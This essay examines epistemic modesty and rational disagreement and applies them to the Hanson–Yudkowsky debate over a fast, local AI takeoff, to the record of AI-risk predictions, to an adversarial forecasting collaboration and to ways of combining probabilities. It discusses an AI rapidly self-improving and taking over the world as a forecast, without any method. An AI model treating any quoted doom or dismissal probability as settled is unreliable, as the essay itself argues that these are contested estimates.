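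Hanson's most vivid example is dreaming. Suppose that people are dreaming a third of the time when they believe they are awake. If that belief were your only evidence, you would have to put the chance that you are dreaming at one in three. But you have much more evidence. Even if dreamers can't tell that they are dreaming, someone who is awake can still know that he is awake, and he need not defer to dreamers.

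Yudkowsky also thinks that doing better than most people is a realistic goal. In many experiments on bias, about 10% of undergraduates do not show the bias, and he hopes to match them with practice. He warns that modesty is especially harmful to ambitious scientists and entrepreneurs, who have to act on information that few others know or accept.

Hanson agreed with much of Yudkowsky's book. Experts often serve the incentives of their institutions, so people acting for themselves can do better than official advice. For example, a driver with a map can sometimes find a better exit than the highway signs suggest, because officials choose signs partly to please residents who want less traffic. But reasonable people could all agree about this, so it doesn't justify disagreement. Yudkowsky also claims that his readers can often tell which side is right when experts disagree. Hanson replied that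 they would have to be more meta-rational than the experts, not just the average person, to do that.

He also objected that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that his clues work, let alone that they work well enough to justify such large disagreements. Suppose that 60% of people who turn out to be right in disputes have studied cognitive biases, compared with 50% of those who turn out to be wrong. Then someone who has studied biases, and would otherwise put their chance of being right at 50%, should raise that estimate only to about 55%. The evidence that one is awake is far stronger than the evidence from having studied biases. The dreaming example therefore shows that modesty has exceptions, but not that an argument with a well-informed opponent is one of them.

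Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence really rests on the belief that he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do. People on many sides of many disputes believe this about themselves, and most of them must be wrong.

Hanson made one large concession, to people trying hard to make a major advance, who need the habit of questioning accepted views. If they are much more likely to succeed when they really are unusually meta-rational, it can make sense for them to assume that they are, at least within that work. This gives them a reason to act on the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Hanson thought that on other topics they should keep wondering whether they have missed signs that they are less meta-rational than the people they disagree with.

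### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Lewis (2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees. After a full discussion, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because over thousands of such trees he would do better by splitting the difference than by favoring either of them. Adam and Beatrice should therefore split it too.

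Adam's 80% already reflects what he saw of the leaves, so giving it extra weight because he saw them himself would count the same evidence twice.

Lewis admits that simple averaging sometimes fails. Suppose someone flips two coins, and two people each see a different coin land heads. Each says there is a 50% chance that both coins are heads. The average is 50%, but once they hear each other's estimates, they know that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%.

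Lewis also distinguishes between two kinds of belief. Your *impression* is how likely something seems on your own reading of the evidence, which he calls your credence "by my lights". Your *all-things-considered belief* also takes account of what other people think. Confusing the two distorts group opinion. Suppose Charlie, another equally good judge, also has an impression of 40%. The average of the three impressions is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and reports that number, the average is 60%, because Adam's impression now counts one and a half times. Lewis therefore recommends telling others your impression but relying on your all-things-considered belief.

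This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about original work. A researcher can develop a theory that seems right to him while accepting that it is probably wrong. If many people do this, one of them may well discover something. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on macroeconomics but thinks a dictator should adopt the consensus policy. Unlike Hanson's concession, this approach doesn't require researchers to assume that they are better than anyone else. But Lewis admits that most people may be unable to spend a career on an idea they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking work may require overconfidence.

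Lewis's view also seems to require him to give it up, because only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement accept views like his. He replies that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and that people should be modest about everything except the rules of modesty. He calls this solution inelegant, and it means that he trusts his own judgment over that of his peers on this one question.

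### Strong evidence of broken minds

Hanson returned to the subject in February 2022, after rereading *Inadequate Equilibria*. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he took what he called an intermediate position.

Hanson warns that you should expect to find fewer of the biases you suspect in your opponent in yourself, and to do better on your favorite tests of intelligence and rationality, even if the two of you are equally biased in different ways. So he suggests checking whether you reliably defer to people who do better on those tests than you do. If you don't, you are probably being stubborn, and would be more accurate if you listened to others more.

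Still, some disagreements are clearly reasonable. Hanson imagines a rock with a message painted on it. According to the message, the rock is a conscious mind that listens to arguments, and it advises the reader to commit suicide. The reader can ignore it, because nothing suggests that the rock can listen. In a more ordinary example, Hanson's wife sometimes wakes him to tell him that he is snoring. Half asleep, he denies it because he doesn't remember hearing any snoring. She can safely disagree with him, because she knows that she is awake and he barely is.

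Hanson concludes from such cases that you may disagree with an apparent consensus of people about as expert as you are only if you have specific evidence that the topic itself strongly impairs the thinking of most people who consider it. A few weak clues are not enough, nor is a general suspicion that your opponents must be biased in some way you can't yet see.

Hanson's main candidate for such an impairment is social desirability bias, the tendency to believe what other people approve of. He uses it to explain why so many people are confident that they have personal evidence of God, although he and Yudkowsky both consider that evidence too weak. This case is harder than the snoring example because believers may never accept his explanation of their faith, whereas Hanson, once awake, can accept that his wife was right.

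Hanson also says that the rule fits many of his own disagreements, since people often call his ideas ugly or disrespectful without offering evidence against them. The rule is convenient for him, but he limits it. He thinks social desirability distorts the consensus only modestly on average, so it justifies only modest disagreement. For example, the idea that UFOs are alien craft may be more likely than respectable people admit but still quite unlikely.

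Lewis would also have you ask, "How are you better?" You may share the experts' bias, and even biased experts may know enough to still be more reliable than you. For example, drug companies want favorable results, but those are easier to get when the drug works.

Hanson gives more room to trust their own judgment to specialists who know nearly as much about a topic as anyone alive but have no credentials. If insights on the topic don't quickly bring money or status, earlier discoverers would have had little to gain and no easy way to persuade anyone, so the lack of agreement is weaker evidence that these specialists are wrong. They should still consider how often such people turn out to be right, and test their ideas as quickly and as hard as they can.

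The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also replied to Hanson's 2017 review, is more permissive than Hanson. In the later *Against Modesty's Bailey*, he agrees that other people's opinions are evidence, but argues that once you understand both the question and why they believe what they do, their belief may give you no further evidence. Like Hanson, he accepts social desirability as a reason to reject a consensus, but he also accepts having paid more attention than the experts or finding their reasoning bad, which people on both sides of a dispute can usually claim.

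Mowshowitz has a stronger point against Hanson's requirement that you be more meta-rational than the experts. You can sometimes see that a consensus estimate is too high or too low even if you couldn't have made one as accurate yourself. A sports fan might correctly spot one mistake by a coach who knows the game far better. But if the coach hears the fan out and still disagrees, they again have to ask which of them is giving the other's opinion too little weight.

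Mowshowitz also describes a meeting between Yudkowsky and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner asked why Yudkowsky wasn't moving his forecast toward those of the many smart people who expected advanced AI later than he did. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider them his epistemic peers. He has since credited Hanson with the argument that if you refuse to defer to someone, you must think you are smarter than they are. Yudkowsky explains that by "smarter" he means a combination of knowledge and accurate self-assessment. This is closer to Cowen and Hanson's idea of meta-rationality than to intelligence, which they treated as largely irrelevant.

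Mowshowitz thinks events have proved Yudkowsky right. But one success is weak evidence for a method unless someone also counts its failures. Lewis's impression is that even the most admired contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance.

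## What does the argument imply for confidence about AI takeoff?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted the theory of disagreement, yet they argued about AI takeoff for weeks on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 without reaching agreement. AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local takeoff, or "foom", in which a single project quickly pulls far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a later live debate between them.

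### The 2008 debate

They both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly". But they disagreed about what makes a mind powerful.

Yudkowsky thought a mind's ability came mostly from its architecture, or basic design, which depends on a few deep insights. He argued that once an AI could improve its own design, each improvement would help it find the next, and it might go from weak to unstoppable within weeks. He said his core argument would still hold if this took two years. One of his reasons was that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, though human brains have only four times the volume and a very similar design.

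Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, meaning many small pieces of knowledge and technique that developers accumulate and share. In that case, the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse but never came close to taking over the computer industry.

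Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would together make it only about a million times as effective. He guessed that taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that so much growth in a week made sense only for the last stage, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology. He expected that reaching the critical point would take some years.

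On November 18, 2008, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", though Yudkowsky wrote the same day that his theory was strong enough only for loose, qualitative conclusions. If Hanson read Yudkowsky correctly, their odds differed by a factor of at least eleven (1:99 against 1:9).

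### How they explained the failure

On November 26, in the middle of the debate, Hanson published a post on bias about the distant future, which *Our Thinking* reproduces. The post draws on psychological research he later used to explain disagreement in general. When people think about distant times, he argued, they become too confident, rely on simple theories, and expect unlikely global events, such as a conflict with a united and alien enemy. The description fits a hostile AI taking over the world, though he didn't name Yudkowsky.

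It also fits Hanson in one respect, because the same post warns against relying too much on trends, and he based his own forecast partly on long-run trends in economic growth. He admitted that being biased toward a belief doesn't make it false.

Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out for himself, whereas growth economists had spent decades testing theirs. Yudkowsky answered in "True Sources of Disagreement" (December 8) that the economists had tested their concepts only on humans. He suspected that the real source of the disagreement was that Hanson treated AIs as black boxes that behave like people but cost less, while he himself wanted to know what happens when someone enlarges, redesigns or speeds up the mind inside.

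Hanson and Yudkowsky even discussed finding a referee. Hanson suggested a colleague who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether the colleague had already heard Hanson's side, since he himself avoided citing a sympathetic AI expert who had already heard his. The colleague had read Hanson's growth paper and liked it.

Yudkowsky thought the hard part was for him and Hanson each to find the true sources of his own beliefs, because neither could directly observe the other's thinking. People who fully trust each other's reasoning could skip this step, as in the nine-state example, but the two evidently didn't trust each other that far.

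### A coin toss and three excuses

In "The Mechanics of Disagreement" (December 10), Yudkowsky used a coin to show what happens when trust is incomplete. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and John and Mary have separate evidence about it. John's evidence favors heads by 4 to 1, so he says the probability of heads is 80%. Mary hears this, combines it with her own evidence, and says 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

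If Mary counted John's evidence at its full 4 to 1, her own must favor tails by 12 to 1, because 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. John should then accept her 25%. But suppose John knows that Mary thinks he overrates his evidence and that she counted it as only 2 to 1. Then her own evidence favors tails by 6 to 1, because 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. If John still believes his evidence deserves 4 to 1 and accepts hers in full, his odds of heads are 4 × 1/6 = 4/6, and he should say 40%.

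Yudkowsky's post gives 57% here, which doesn't follow. John would get 57% if he multiplied his own odds of 4 to 1 by Mary's final odds of 1 to 3. That would count some of his evidence twice, because her final odds already include it.

John now says 40% and Mary says 25%, although each has taken account of the other's evidence. They differ only over whether John's evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 or 2 to 1, so they are arguing about how reliable John is. John knows more than Mary about how he reached his estimate, but he has more reason to overrate himself. Yudkowsky thought that in practice such arguments trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

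He listed three excuses that people might give for continuing to disagree:

- The other person's arguments are clearly flawed.
- The other person clearly hasn't taken my arguments into account.
- The other person clearly trusts himself too much, while I discount my own beliefs fairly.

He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. The word "clearly" was meant as a safeguard. If even onlookers can't see the other person's fault, perhaps you shouldn't be confident that it exists.

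Hanson replied that the excuses have another weakness. If you knew that your opponent would keep disagreeing only when you clearly had one of these faults, his persistence would be evidence that you had one, and you should back down. The excuses therefore help only someone who thinks he applies them more carefully than his opponent does, which is again a claim to be the better judge.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, live, at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and the audience votes give a rough idea of how the disagreement looked to onlookers. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. Hanson made little of his gain because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. The nearly even split among people who had just heard both sides suggests that neither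 man was clearly at fault.

Hanson, with his "less than 1%", and Yudkowsky, with his expectation of a foom, should therefore both have been less confident, unless one had good evidence that he was the more reliable judge. Under the rule Hanson adopted in 2022, he would need specific evidence that the topic badly impairs most people's thinking to justify his confidence. The bias he describes in thinking about the distant future is a candidate, but it should affect him too. He could also say that he was deferring to specialists, since most AI researchers and growth economists would have expected much slower growth. Yudkowsky objected that the economists had studied only humans, but that is hardly a reason to give their views no weight at all, only less.

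### Whose record is better?

Onlookers have no estimate of their own to defend, but they still have to decide how much to trust each side. One way is to look at each side's past predictions. Ben Garfinkel did this for Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has not softened his view since, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

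Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence by Yudkowsky. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

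In his 2011 rematch with Hanson over AI takeoff, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought his reasons, such as the fact that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, were far too weak for such an extreme forecast. Garfinkel added that AI had since advanced through huge amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side better.

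Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One critic in the comments replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look reliable partly because they make few bold claims. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. The critic also suspected that Yudkowsky reports his impressions, in Lewis's sense, while others report their all-things-considered beliefs. If so, comparing their numbers makes Yudkowsky look worse than he is.

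Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's long study of the subject against his record. So Garfinkel's post gives more reason to discount Yudkowsky's certainty than to give his views the same weight as everyone else's.

Hanson's record on AI is mixed too. In 2008, he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct programming was many decades away, and he guessed that emulations of human brains would come first. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. The researcher Paul Christiano has since become the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, so doubts about emulation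 are now only weak evidence against that view. Yudkowsky didn't foresee the success of machine learning either. In a December 7, 2008 post, he recalled being asked whether his AI used neural networks and answering "emphatically not".

By December 2026, several companies had models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected than a single project far ahead of the rest would have been. But AI was also doing a growing share of AI research, which is the feedback loop Yudkowsky described. If the loop becomes strong enough, one company could still pull away. The probabilities from 2008 are little help because they were about hand-coded AI, and today's systems learn from data.

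In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind. Evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would especially influence him. The two sides can therefore look for such evidence rather than only judging each other's character.

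### Does discussion help?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people on opposite sides could make progress in this way. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is broader than whether there will be a fast, local takeoff.

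In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group and the skeptics did not move substantially toward each other. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the risk from AI at 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200.

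The participants also looked for questions, resolvable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow their twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. They were much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including major declines in population or well-being, which the concerned group put at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. So they disagreed partly about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

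This is the kind of persistent disagreement that Cowen and Hanson describe, though the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, so they were probably more stubborn than most. The result also doesn't show which group, if either, trusted itself too much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study as exploring the "limits" of such collaborations.

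### What should an onlooker believe?

Suppose one person puts the chance of a fast, local takeoff at 1% and another puts it at 70%. An onlooker who trusts them equally might want to settle in the middle, but there are several ways to calculate it:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | about 36% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds (1:99 and 7:3) | about 13% |
| Multiply the odds, as in the coin example | about 2% |

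Averaging the probabilities makes sense if the onlooker thinks one of the two has the right model but can't tell which. The geometric mean makes sense if both have read the same evidence but made different errors. It gives more weight to the 1%, because 1% is much further from even odds than 70% is. Multiplying is right only if both started from even odds and have entirely separate evidence, which is unlikely if they have read the same arguments about AI.

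An onlooker can't tell from the theory of disagreement which of these situations they are in. The choice also affects real forecasts. In the 2023 experiment, the plain average of the two groups' estimates is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives less than 2%.

An onlooker also has to decide whose opinions to count. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced between the surveys, so the results aren't directly comparable. But someone who defers to "informed people" could end up near either group's average.

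Giving more weight to people who know the subject doesn't settle this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This pattern could appear even if the arguments for concern were weak, because people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety. Concerned people may still take it as proof that the skeptics haven't considered their arguments.

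Modesty therefore counts against both confident predictions of doom and confident dismissals, but it doesn't provide a figure to replace them. Being less confident of disaster also doesn't mean taking fewer precautions. Someone who lowers their estimate from 70% to 13% still has strong reason to be careful, since few people would board a plane with a 13% chance of crashing. If they had started at 1% instead, they would now have far more reason to be careful than before.

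The bigger change is in how AI compares with other dangers. If AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a later pandemic matters in only one future out of a hundred. At 50%, it matters in half of them, so the same work is worth fifty times as much. Garfinkel worried about excessive deference to Yudkowsky partly because people who are too sure of doom may neglect other risks. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover at less than 1% but still thought some people should be working on friendly AI.
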